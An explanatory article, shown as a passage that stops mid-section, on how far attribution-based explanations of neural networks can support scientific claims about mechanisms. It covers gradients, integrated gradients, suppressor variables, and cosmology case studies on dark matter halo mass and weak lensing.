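# Trusting Mechanisms Suggested by AI Explanations When No One Knows the True Answer

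## What an explanation of a model shows, and what a mechanism claim needs

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is a family of techniques for working out how a trained machine-learning model gets from its inputs to its outputs. Engineers use them to inspect their own software, for example to check whether a medical classifier responds to the tumour or to something else in the image. Scientists also use them to make discoveries. They train a neural network to predict something they do not understand, apply an explanation technique to it, and treat the result as a clue to how nature works. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) cites examples from neuroscience, biochemistry, physics, economics and the earth sciences. Such an interpretation can be right, or it can be plausible but false, and when nobody knows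 how the phenomenon works, scientists cannot check it against a known answer.

### What a network learns from examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is the rectifier, ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise.

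In supervised learning, the most common arrangement, researchers collect many pairs (x, y), where x is a list of measured inputs, or features, and y is the outcome they want to predict. A training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until its output f(x) is close to y on those pairs, and the researchers then test the network on pairs they held back. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that uses the age and medical history of critical care patients to predict which of them will die.

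Training favours any function whose outputs match the recorded outcomes, whether or not the regularities it relies on are causal. This flexibility is part of the attraction for scientists. As Haufe and colleagues note, a disease might depend on a complex, unsuspected interaction of genetic factors. A network may use such an interaction even where classical statistical analysis would miss it. The interaction would then be encoded in the network's parameters, and scientists hope that an explanation technique can present it in a form people can read. Gianmarco Mengaldo, in a chapter of the *AI4X Roadmap* by Dale, Kazeev and colleagues (2025), counts the discovery of new knowledge among the main purposes of XAI in science. He also warns of "illusionary explanations", because researchers commonly assume that the techniques' results are correct and reproducible when often they are neither.

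### How the main methods score an input

Most of these techniques produce attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to the model's output in one case. For an image, the scores form a map with one value per pixel.

The simplest score is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, arrived at it by starting from a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, where the size of the weight on a pixel plainly measures how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the gradients. A picture of their absolute values is a saliency map. (Many authors use the term loosely for any attribution map.)

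A gradient measures sensitivity, and sensitivity differs from contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar does far more good in the second investment. But suppose the investor put in $100,000 and $1,000. The first investment then accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000, and the ranking turns round. Multiplying each gradient by the value of its input gives the contribution:

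$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

This works for a linear model and can fail for a network whose output flattens out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, take the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient and the product are both zero, although the output would have been 0 without the input. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from a reference input x′, the baseline, to the actual input:

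$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the slope in the example is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The researcher has to choose the baseline, which stands for the absence of the input. In object recognition, it is usually an all-black image. Each score is relative to the baseline, so a different baseline can give different scores for the same network and input.

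Another approach does without slopes: change an input and see what happens to the output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output responded. For a single input the occlusion score is

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = 0)$$

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, extend the idea. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that input is switched from its baseline to its actual value, taken over every possible order of switching the inputs one by one.

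These methods can disagree without any of them containing a mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients and Shapley values on the function min(x₁, x₂), with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, and the other scores are easy to add:

| Method | Score for x₁ = 1 | Score for x₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Input times gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
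| Occlusion | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

The smaller input sets the output, so the gradient methods give it all the credit. Removing either input makes the output zero, so occlusion gives both full credit, and its scores add up to twice the output. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer their own method's answer to the Shapley answer. Ancona and colleagues proved that input times gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion agree when the model is linear and the baseline is zero.

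### Phenomenon, model and explanation

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes. Faithfulness concerns only the model, so it doesn't establish that the explanation is true of nature. Oh and Jin describe a chain in which the explanation approximates the model and the model approximates the phenomenon. The phenomenon is the part of the world under study, the model is the network trained to predict it, and the explanation is an account of how the network makes its predictions. Anyone who uses an attribution map to learn about nature therefore makes two inferences, from explanation to model and from model to phenomenon, and either can be wrong.

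An explanation may be wrong about the model. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complain that researchers too often fail to check for this. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, provide evidence that it happens. They found that five popular methods marked a watermark as important even for networks trained on images without watermarks.

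An explanation may also be accurate for a model that predicts well but does not work as the world does. In a 2021 case that Oh and Jin retell, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but saliency methods showed that they relied partly on laterality markers, the tags that radiographers place on the film to tell left from right. An experiment confirmed this, as swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, and the markers revealed which source an image came from. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The saliency maps were correct about the networks, but recognising that a marker is not part of a disease took knowledge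 of radiology that the maps do not contain. Even a perfect score on the test data would not have shown that the networks detected the disease itself, since, as *AttributionLab* (2023) points out, a model can be 100 per cent accurate on a dataset without having learned the process that produced the labels.

The mechanism of a natural phenomenon is the set of causes that produce it and the way they are organised. Neurologists speak of confabulation when a patient sincerely fills a gap in memory with something that did not happen. By analogy, a confabulated mechanism is a plausible but false account of how the model works, how the phenomenon works, or both. People can produce one without carelessness or bad faith. Leavitt and Morcos observe that an evocative picture can give people a strong feeling of comprehension whether or not it represents anything faithfully. Expert judgment is a weak defence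 because experts may accept a false account that fits their expectations, or reject a true one when the network has exploited a pattern that nobody knew about.

### A worked example

A gap between model and world can exist even when the data are clean, the model is perfect and the explanation is faithful, not only when the dataset is biased like the X-ray collection.

Suppose a researcher wants to recover a signal s from two instruments. One of them picks up the signal together with some interference n, and the other picks up only the interference:

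$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The signal and the interference vary independently. This example comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), where the instruments are channels recording brain activity and the interference could be the patient's heartbeat. The best possible model is f(x) = x₁ − x₂, which returns the signal s exactly.

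Let s = 2 and n = 5. The instruments read 7 and 5, and the model outputs 2. The slopes are +1 and −1, so input times gradient, with a baseline of zero, gives +7 for x₁ and −5 for x₂. Because the model is linear, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values give the same scores. The scores add up to 2, as completeness requires.

The scores are faithful because the model does subtract x₂, and without that input its answer would be 7. But x₂ contains no information about the signal, so someone who saw only that instrument could do no better than guess. If the interference were 50, the scores would be +52 and −50, while the signal would still be 2. The score of x₂ is always −n, so it measures the heartbeat.

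A researcher using a network for discovery does not know how the two readings arise, and could easily take the −5 to mean that whatever x₂ measures reduces the signal. That mechanism would be confabulated, even though the model is perfect and the explanation describes it correctly. The +7 does not support a causal claim either, because the signal produces the reading x₁. Tampering with either instrument would change the model's output but not the signal.

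With a baseline of 5 for both inputs, the scores become +2 and 0, which looks like the right answer. But to see why 5 is the proper choice, the researcher must already know that x₂ is pure interference and that x₁ contains the same interference.

### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable, a term for which A. J. Conger published a revised definition in 1974. A suppressor has no statistical association with the outcome, but it improves the prediction because it is related to another input that does have one. A confounder, such as the source of the X-ray images, creates a real but misleading association with the outcome. A model that relies on a confounder tends to fail when the data change, whereas using a suppressor usually makes a model better. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues note in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor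 Variables* (2023) that explanation methods do not distinguish between the two.

Suppressors don't always look like noise. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model corrects each reading for the patient's age. An explanation method then gives age a score even though the disease doesn't depend on it.

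Suppressors can also have large scores. The 2013 neuroimaging paper includes a second example, in which two groups of measurements differ on only one channel. That channel has a correlation of 0.83 with group membership, and the other has a correlation of 0.04. But the noise on the two channels is correlated, and the best linear classifier, which reaches a correlation of 0.92, gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The paper describes a hypothetical surgeon who uses such weights to decide where to cut.

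The neuroimaging paper covered the weights of linear models, and later work extended its point to the methods that scientists apply to neural networks. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reported benchmark tests in which many popular methods marked suppressors as important. Wilming and colleagues then derived the scores algebraically for a similar problem with two inputs. Whenever the noise on the two inputs is correlated, the gradient, permutation importance (which shuffles an input's values and measures the loss of accuracy) and several other methods give the suppressor a nonzero score. Common tests of faithfulness don't catch this, because they remove an input and look for a drop in performance, and removing a suppressor does make the predictions worse.

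The neuroimaging paper offers a partial remedy, which is to replace each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output, called an activation pattern. In the worked example the output equals s, so the pattern for x₂ is the covariance of n with s, which is zero, and the pattern for x₁ is the variance of s. Brain researchers use this correction, for example in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends it to nonlinear models by fitting a simple linear model around one data point at a time and converting that model's weights in the same way.

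The correction describes the data, whereas the raw scores describe the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that a researcher has to decide which of the two an attribution should describe, and they found that the better choice differed between a credit-risk model and a biological discovery problem. For discovery, an account of the data is at least a better place to start, but it still describes only associations. The pattern for x₁ correctly indicates that the reading is associated with the signal, but not which of them produces the other, and a confounder would also be associated with the signal.

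### What "no one knows the ground truth" means

Ground truth is the correct answer against which one could score a claim. In the worked example it is available, because whoever wrote the equations knows what each instrument measures. In research it is usually available only in part. Researchers can often check outcomes. For example, a laboratory test shows whether a patient was infected, and a forecast of next month's weather can be checked once the month has passed. Researchers can also inspect the model's parameters and change an input as often as necessary to see how the output responds, so a claim about what the network computes is testable in principle, though testing it may be hard.

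No dataset records why each outcome occurred. A network's predictions can therefore score excellently for accuracy, and its explanation for faithfulness, while the scientist's claim about the mechanism has no score. Oh and Jin argue that improving the predictions or the explanation's faithfulness would not provide a score for the mechanism.

Evidence that an explanation has identified the real mechanism has to come from outside the network. It may be an independent theory of the phenomenon or results from a similar system whose workings are known. The most direct evidence comes from an intervention, in which researchers change the supposed cause in the world and see whether the outcome changes as expected. Without such evidence, an explanation can at best offer what philosophers of science call a how-possibly account, a candidate worth investigating, rather than a how-actually account, which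 identifies the real mechanism. The evidence researchers can get varies greatly between fields. A biologist can often edit the cell being modeled and measure again, while an astronomer can rerun the universe only in simulation.

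## Dark matter haloes: removing information and retraining

Cosmologists routinely simulate the history of the universe, and some have trained neural networks on the results to learn why structures form as they do. They study dark matter, an invisible substance that outweighs ordinary matter about five to one. Gravity gathers dark matter into clumps called haloes, and galaxies form inside them. An N-body simulation starts from the early universe, which was nearly uniform but very slightly denser in some places, and computes how gravity moves millions of dark matter particles from then until today.

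Researchers know which halo each simulated particle ended up in, and they wrote the laws of gravity into the code. But running the simulation doesn't show them which features of the starting conditions gave a halo its mass. In *Deep learning insights into cosmological structure formation*, Lucie-Smith, Peiris and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to investigate whether a halo's mass depends on the shape of the early density field or only on its average density.

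### Spheres and ellipsoids

The simplest theory of halo formation treats a dense patch of the early universe as a sphere and ignores how its density varies with direction. Cosmologists describe density by the contrast δ, the fractional excess over the cosmic average. They scale δ forward to today as if it had kept growing in the simple way it did at first. A sphere collapses if its average δ exceeds about 1.69, and the halo's mass is the matter inside the largest such sphere.

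Real patches are not spheres, and the matter around them pulls on them unevenly, much as the Moon pulls unevenly on the oceans. The tidal shear describes this uneven pull. If Φ is the gravitational potential, its components are

$$T_{ij} = \partial_i\,\partial_j\Phi \;-\; \frac{\delta_{ij}}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\partial_k^2\,\Phi$$

where ∂ᵢ is the rate of change along axis i, and δᵢⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. The second term subtracts the part of the pull that depends only on the local density. What remains is the stretching and squeezing along particular directions.

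In theories of ellipsoidal collapse, shear changes the density a patch needs to become a halo. The best-known version, by Sheth and Tormen, predicts the number of haloes of each mass much better than spherical theories do, and many cosmologists took this as evidence that shear helps to set a halo's mass. Lucie-Smith and colleagues object that the model makes this prediction without using the measured shear of any patch. Arguments about shear motivate the free parameters it adds to the spherical theory, but cosmologists fit those parameters to simulations, so the improvement may come from the fitting.

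### Adding shear to a model built from decision trees

The group began with simpler models than neural networks. In *Machine learning cosmological structure formation* (2018), they predicted whether each particle would end up in a halo above a chosen mass, and found that adding information about shear improved the predictions little. In *An interpretable machine learning framework for dark matter halo formation* (2019), Lucie-Smith, Peiris and Pontzen then predicted the mass itself, for haloes of roughly 2.5 × 10¹¹ to 2.5 × 10¹³ times the mass of the Sun.

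They described the early surroundings of each particle by the average density in 50 spheres of different sizes. They trained a model to predict the mass of the particle's halo from these 50 numbers. The model consisted of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. They trained another model on the same densities plus two measures of shear for every sphere, for a total of 150 numbers. If shear affects mass in a way that density does not capture, the model with shear should predict mass more accurately.

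To compare the two, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a probability distribution Q departs from a reference distribution P:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \int P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,dx$$

The divergence is zero only if P and Q are identical, and it grows when Q gives a low probability to values that are common under P. P was the true distribution of particles over halo masses, and Q was the distribution that a model predicted. Across six simulations, the divergence averaged 0.0353 for density alone and 0.0305 with shear added. The average improvement, 0.0049, was four times its standard error, which most scientists would call a clear effect, but it was only half as large as the density-only model's variation from one simulation to another.

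Lucie-Smith and colleagues had tested these models on particles from the same simulation that supplied the training data. When they tested the models on four other simulations, adding shear made the divergence slightly worse, by 0.0035 on average. The additional inputs had apparently let the trees fit peculiarities of the training simulation. If the researchers had stopped at the significance test, they might have reported a role for shear. Instead they concluded that they could find no physical information about the final mass in the shear. Their measure is coarse, however, because a model can assign the wrong masses to individual particles and still get the overall distribution right.

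### Removing direction and training again

Trees can use only the quantities that someone has chosen to compute, and shear is only one way a density field can vary with direction. For the 2021 study, Lucie-Smith and colleagues therefore used a three-dimensional convolutional network, which slides small filters over raw data and learns which patterns the filters should respond to. Each input was a cube of the early density field, 75 volume elements (voxels) on a side, centred on one particle's starting position. The network predicted the mass of the halo that the particle would join. It had about 2.1 million parameters and was trained on 200,000 particles from 20 simulations.

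The researchers then removed the information about how density changes with direction from the particle. They divided each cube into 20 concentric shells around the particle and replaced the density of every voxel with the average for its shell, which preserved only how density changes with distance. They trained the same architecture from scratch on the altered cubes and had the original and new networks predict masses for the same test particles.

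A network trained only on natural density fields may do badly on smoothed ones simply because they are unfamiliar. Retraining avoids this problem, since a network trained on smoothed fields from the start can learn to make the best use of the information they contain. Removal and retraining is therefore a test of the data more than of any one network. It measures how well this kind of network can predict mass without directional information. The comparison would not show whether the network trained on full cubes still responds to directional patterns that merely duplicate information in the shell averages.

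Unchanged accuracy is easier to interpret than a fall in accuracy, provided the learner could have used the deleted information and the remaining inputs cannot replace it. A fall would not have shown that direction affects mass, because deleting a suppressor variable also makes predictions worse.

Lucie-Smith and colleagues did not rely on saliency maps because they thought such tools had been of limited use for learning anything new from physics data. A saliency map would also suit this question poorly because it marks the voxels that affect a prediction, and a spherical average and a directional pattern can involve exactly the same voxels.

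Alokda and Porciani (2025), in *Segmenting proto-halos with vision transformers*, did try maps on a similar problem. They trained networks to mark the regions of the early universe that later become haloes, then applied Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to show which parts of the input contributed most to a prediction. The highlights clustered near the edges of the halo-forming regions when the input was density, and spread through the interiors when it was shear. The numerical correlations between the maps and the physical fields were only about 0.2 to 0.3, and the researchers decided that visual inspection could not support firm conclusions, even though the pattern looks like a finding about physics.

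### How large a difference 0.03 is

For the networks, Lucie-Smith and colleagues computed the divergence between distributions of errors. The error for one particle is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{M_{\text{predicted}}}{M_{\text{true}}}$$

so a model whose errors are more widely spread has a broader distribution of Δ. They reported four values:

| Models compared | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Network on full cubes, and random guessing | 0.40 |
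| Network on full cubes, and network on shell averages | 0.03 |
| Network on full cubes, and decision trees on spherical densities | 0.03 |
| Network on shell averages, and decision trees on spherical densities | 0.03 |

The random guesser draws masses from the overall distribution of halo masses without looking at the density field. A divergence of 0.03 is small next to 0.40, and the researchers concluded that removing direction does not significantly reduce accuracy. But they also report that the divergence varies by only about 0.001 when they train the same model from different random seeds. Since 0.03 is about thirty times that variation, the choice of seed is unlikely to explain it, and the two networks do seem to differ slightly.

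It is hard to say what the difference between the two networks consists of. The shells were about four voxels thick, so averaging over them removed fine detail in distance as well as direction. The divergence also has no sign, so it does not show which network was more accurate. The decision trees used essentially the same information as the shell-averaged network but also differed from it by 0.03, which suggests that a change of learning method can produce a divergence of this size without any directional information. A change of method cannot explain the gap between the two networks, though, because they had the same architecture.

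The scale of the measure can mislead as well. Suppose that two error distributions are bell curves with the same centre, and that Q is r times as wide as P. Then

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \ln r + \frac{1}{2r^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Setting r = 1.2 gives a divergence of 0.03, and r = 2.2 gives 0.40. A divergence less than a tenth of that for random guessing could therefore correspond to errors 20 per cent wider, compared with 120 per cent wider for random guessing. The real errors are skewed and have long tails, so this illustrates the scale rather than estimating the loss.

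Other evidence in the study favours the researchers' reading. They plotted the errors of both networks with bands for five random seeds, and the plots look alike in three mass ranges and for particles from the inner, middle and outer parts of haloes. However, the researchers used a better test elsewhere in the study. To check whether distant matter affects a halo's mass, they trained the network on the gravitational potential instead of the density, and compared the resulting divergences with those between density networks that differed only in their seeds. The values were similar. The same comparison for the shell averages would have shown whether "no significant change" was the right description. Without it, the evidence supports the claim that direction adds little to this network's accuracy, which is weaker than the claim that direction has no role in setting a halo's mass.

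### Whether the network could have found a directional signal

Even a divergence of zero would mean little if the network could not learn the relevant patterns. A positive control guards against this by showing that the method would have found an effect if there had been one. Lucie-Smith and colleagues gave the same architecture an easier problem, predicting halo masses from the present-day density field, in which the haloes have already formed. The correlation between predicted and true masses was 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

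To do this well, the network has to locate the edges of haloes of very different sizes and estimate the mass inside them. The control therefore makes it unlikely that the network is unable to detect structures of a particular size. It is much weaker evidence that the network could detect a faint directional signal, because a finished halo stands out sharply from its surroundings and its mass can be read almost directly from the input. Any effect of shear in the early field, by contrast, might be a small correction to a prediction that is already very uncertain.

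The researchers could have made the control more relevant by averaging the present-day cubes over shells too, then retraining the network. A particle often lies to one side of its halo, so removing direction should make the halo's mass harder to predict. A fall in accuracy would have shown that the network can use direction when it matters a lot.

A planted signal would be more informative still. A researcher could leave the early density fields as they are and alter the masses:

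$$\log M' = \log M + k\,s$$

Here s measures the shear around each particle, adjusted to be independent of the spherical averages and to have a standard deviation of 1, and k sets the strength of the signal. The researcher knows that direction matters in the altered masses, and by how much, so a network trained on full cubes should predict them better than one trained on shell averages. Lowering k until this advantage disappears would give a detection limit. The null result for the real masses would then show that any effect of this kind is weaker than that limit, rather than only that none was found.

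The bell-curve arithmetic shows why such a limit would be useful. Suppose the errors of the full-cube network have a spread of σ, and that this network picks up the planted signal completely. The shell-averaged network cannot predict the planted part, so its errors have a spread of √(σ² + k²). If k is two-thirds of σ, this spread is 20 per cent larger than σ, and the divergence is 0.03. Under these simplified assumptions, a directional effect two-thirds as large as the full-cube network's ordinary error would produce the divergence that the study reports as no significant change.

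### The case for shear, and tests by other groups

Sheth has continued to argue that shear matters. Musso and Sheth (2024), in *The role of energy shear in the collapse of protohaloes*, took haloes from finished simulations and traced their particles back to the patches they had occupied in the early universe, which cosmologists call protohaloes. For each patch they measured an energy overdensity ε and an energy shear, relatives of density and tidal shear that they consider more directly related to the physics of collapse. Patches with more shear turned out to have a higher ε, and a simple formula accounted for most of the scatter:

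$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\varepsilon_c^2 + v_+^2}, \qquad \varepsilon_c \approx 2.2$$

The quantity v₊ measures how unequal the pull is along the patch's three axes. When the pull is equal, v₊ is zero and a patch needs an ε of about 2.2 to become a halo by today. When v₊ is 3, the patch needs an ε of about 3.7.

This does not flatly contradict the network result. Musso and Sheth start with the outline of each patch and examine how dense it had to be to collapse, whereas the network has to infer the mass from the surroundings of a single particle, without being given the outline. Shear could therefore shift the threshold for collapse and still add little to the network's prediction.

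The choice of particles may also matter, because Lucie-Smith and colleagues trained and tested only on particles that end up in haloes. At random places in the early universe, shear and density are statistically independent, so density could not stand in for shear after a researcher removed it. In protohaloes, however, the two are strongly correlated, as Musso and Sheth show for their energy-based versions. Among the selected particles, the average density may therefore carry some information about shear, which would make shear look more dispensable than it is. The selection also means that the network result does not show whether shear helps determine which particles join a halo at all.

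López-Cano, Stücker and colleagues (2023) also examined that question in *Characterizing structure formation through instance segmentation*. They trained two networks, one to pick out the particles that join haloes and one to sort them into individual haloes, and then changed the inputs. Adding a uniform excess of density made the predicted haloes heavier and caused some to merge. Adding a tidal field of similar strength, with the density unchanged, altered the shapes of the protohaloes but had much less effect on typical masses, "if at all". They consider this consistent with Lucie-Smith and colleagues' finding about mass, but stress that direction matters for which particles end up in which halo. They changed the networks' inputs, not a simulated universe, so the results show what the networks had learned.

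López-Cano and colleagues also predicted masses more accurately than the 2021 network did. They suggest that assigning the same mass to all particles in a halo helped. Whatever the reason, the earlier network had left some predictive information unused, which weakens any inference from its failure to benefit from directional information. To estimate how much could be predicted, the team ran pairs of simulations whose starting conditions differed only in details too fine for the network's input. The two runs agreed on whether a particle joined a halo for 90.3 per cent of particles, and the network was right for 86.4 per cent. Readers can compare these figures to judge how much an undiscovered influence could still improve the predictions.

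Alokda and Porciani added shear to their networks' input instead of removing it. The networks assigned each voxel of the early universe to one of six ranges of halo mass or to no halo. Adding shear to density raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 85.2 to 85.8 per cent. It raised the accuracy of a transformer, an architecture better at relating distant parts of an input, from 92.4 to 93.1 per cent. Alokda and Porciani describe the information in density and shear as complementary.

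The gains are small, and the published accuracies don't include a range across random seeds. At least two things besides an effect of shear on mass could explain the gains. The networks received small cubes, and the shear in each cube depends partly on matter outside it, so adding shear may have helped by supplying information about that matter. Shear may also have helped the networks decide where a protohalo ends, which was part of the task, since López-Cano and colleagues found that tides matter for this.

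The most direct test would be to change the shear around a patch in the simulation, keep its spherically averaged density the same, and run the universe forward. Storck, Cadiou and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Exploring the causal effect of cosmic filaments on dark matter halos*. They cut the starting patches of five haloes out of one simulated universe and inserted each into another universe at nine different distances from a large filament of matter. The haloes' masses hardly changed, but their spin and their orientation relative to the filament changed considerably. This shows that later events outside a patch have little influence on mass, at least for these five haloes. However, the researchers deliberately kept the density, velocity and tides inside each patch the same, so the experiment did not test the effect of the initial shear there.

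*The causal effect of environment on halo mass and concentration* (2021) used an earlier version of the technique that fixed only the density. Storck and colleagues point out that the tides inside the patch could then vary slightly. Neither experiment varied the shear by a chosen amount.

Together, the studies make it fairly likely that a halo's mass depends mostly on average density, and that direction matters more for the shape of the region that collapses. They do not establish that shear has no effect on mass.

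### Compressing the data into a few numbers

Lucie-Smith's group later built the interpretation into the network, as planned in *Deep learning insights*. *Discovering the building blocks of dark matter halo density profiles* (2022) did this for a different property, the density profile, which describes how a halo's density falls from its centre outwards. The network's encoder compresses the three-dimensional density field around a halo into a few numbers, called latent variables. Its decoder predicts the density at a given distance from the centre, using only that distance and the latent variables.

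All the information the network uses to predict the profile must pass through the latent variables, so a researcher has to interpret, for example, three numbers rather than millions of parameters. Researchers can also run a removal test by retraining the network with one fewer variable. If accuracy falls, the missing variable carried information that the others did not.

To find out what each variable represents, the researchers measure its mutual information with known quantities. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and unlike ordinary correlation, it also detects nonlinear relationships. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of two quantities and the distribution they would have if they were independent. *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability* (2022) applied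 it to 4,332 haloes, comparing each of three latent variables with the density at 13 distances from the centre.

*A deep learning model for the density profiles of subhaloes in IllustrisTNG* (2024) extended the approach to subhaloes, which are smaller haloes inside larger ones, in the IllustrisTNG simulations. Three variables were again enough to give an accurate density profile. One captured most of the variation in density at every distance from the centre, while the other two carried less information but were still necessary. The pattern was similar in simulations with dark matter alone and in those that also included ordinary matter, although both come from the same project.

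This design makes it easier to describe the network faithfully, because researchers can vary one latent variable, hold the others fixed and see how the predicted profile changes. The physical interpretation is less secure. High mutual information between a latent variable and, say, a halo's density near its centre justifies describing the variable in those terms, but it would be just as high if both reflected a third property of the halo, such as when it formed.

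## Weak gravitational lensing and single galaxies: explanations that may describe the simulator

The halo experiments used simulations to study the effects of gravity, whose laws are well known. Other cosmologists train networks on simulations to measure the real universe. They cannot train on real data alone, because there is only one universe, with one average density. They therefore simulate many universes, choosing the density of each, and train a network to recover that density from quantities an astronomer might observe. Even if an explanation describes such a network correctly, and the network has captured how the simulator works, the simulator may not match the real universe.

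The studies below concern two quantities, Ωₘ and σ₈. Ωₘ is the average density of matter as a fraction of the critical density, the density at which space would be flat. It is about 0.3 in the real universe. σ₈ measures how unevenly matter is spread.

### Attribution maps for gravitational lensing

Gravity bends light, so matter between Earth and a distant galaxy slightly distorts the galaxy's image. Astronomers can map this matter by averaging the distortions of many galaxies. The value at each point of the map is the convergence, κ. It is positive where the line of sight crosses more matter than average and negative where it crosses less, as in the large, nearly empty regions called voids.

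In *Interpreting deep learning models for weak lensing*, Zorrilla Matilla, Sharma and colleagues (2020) studied a convolutional network that estimates Ωₘ and σ₈ from weak lensing maps. The maps came from simulations of dark matter alone, with 512 maps for each of 101 combinations of the two parameters. To check that the network had found something new, the researchers first added its estimates to a combination of standard statistics, such as the number of peaks of each height. This shrank the range of plausible parameter values by about 20 per cent.

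They then compared seven attribution methods, which gave conflicting results. Three highlighted dense regions, such as those around peaks. The gradient and input-times-gradient methods gave dense regions little relevance and highlighted low-density areas. A cosmologist might well have preferred the maps that highlighted peaks, because the highlights matched structures visible in the input.

To choose between the methods, the researchers replaced the network's trained parameters with random numbers and computed the attribution maps again. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so a map that hardly changes cannot show what the trained network learned. For deep Taylor decomposition, one of the methods that highlighted dense regions, the rank correlation between the maps from the trained and randomized networks was 0.99. Only the gradient and input times gradient showed no statistically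 detectable correlation, so the researchers used these two for the rest of the study.

This test can expose a method whose maps largely reproduce the input, but a method can pass without being faithful. The threshold for passing was also somewhat arbitrary. The researchers rejected one method over a correlation of −0.011, which was detectable only because each map has more than 260,000 pixels. That method's maps looked very similar to those of input times gradient, which passed.

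### How noise changed the explanation

The researchers squared each pixel's score and added up the squares within different ranges of κ, both for a network trained on perfect maps and for one trained on maps with realistic noise. The noise arises because galaxies are not naturally round, so astronomers cannot tell exactly how much of a galaxy's shape is due to lensing.

| Share of the total relevance | Gradient | Input times gradient |
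|---|---|---|
| Perfect maps, regions with negative κ | 86% | 83% |
| Noisy maps, regions with negative κ | 13% | 2% |
| Noisy maps, κ more than three standard deviations above zero | 36% | 68% |

In the perfect maps, the individual pixels with the highest scores had extreme values, especially negative ones. This fits earlier work on simulated maps, which found most of the cosmological information in large voids. But those maps also contained noise, though somewhat less, and in the noisy maps here the network relied mainly on dense regions. Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues explain the change by saying that noise drowned out the weak signal from low-density regions. Two results that don't depend on attribution methods support this explanation. When noise was added, the standard statistics most sensitive to voids lost more of their power than the others, and the network's estimates became more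 closely correlated with the number of high peaks.

The simulated universes were the same in both cases, so the scores show which parts of a particular kind of data were useful to a particular network, rather than where cosmological information lies in the universe in general. The researchers say their result needs checking with more realistic galaxy distributions, noise and measurement errors.

The simulations also left out ordinary matter, which is hard to simulate accurately and affects dense regions more than voids. With realistic noise, the network depended mostly on dense regions, where its training data were probably least realistic.

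*Massive νs through the CNN lens* (2024) applied integrated gradients to networks that estimate neutrino mass from lensing maps, and again the scores were highest in the emptiest and densest regions. But the pattern largely disappeared when the researchers sorted the pixels of noisy maps by their values before the noise was added. Noise can make an ordinary pixel look extreme, so a high score for extreme pixels doesn't necessarily mean that the network is using real voids or concentrations of matter.

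### Estimating the density of the universe from one galaxy

Villaescusa-Navarro, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Cosmology with one galaxy?*, tested whether a network could estimate Ωₘ from the properties of a single galaxy. They used CAMELS, a collection of thousands of simulations, many of which include gas, stars and black holes as well as dark matter. Simulations of this size can't follow individual stars, so programmers write approximate rules, called subgrid physics, for how stars form and how exploding stars and black holes heat and expel gas (feedback). *Cosmological Simulations of Galaxies* (2025) notes that simulations with different rules or numerical methods can make different predictions for the same galaxy properties.

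The team took 1,000 simulations from each of two codes, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA. Each simulation had its own values of Ωₘ (between 0.1 and 0.5), σ₈ and four feedback settings. Given 17 properties of one IllustrisTNG galaxy, a neural network estimated Ωₘ with a typical error of 0.034 and an error bar of about 10 per cent. The test galaxies came from simulations left out of training. The network could not estimate σ₈.

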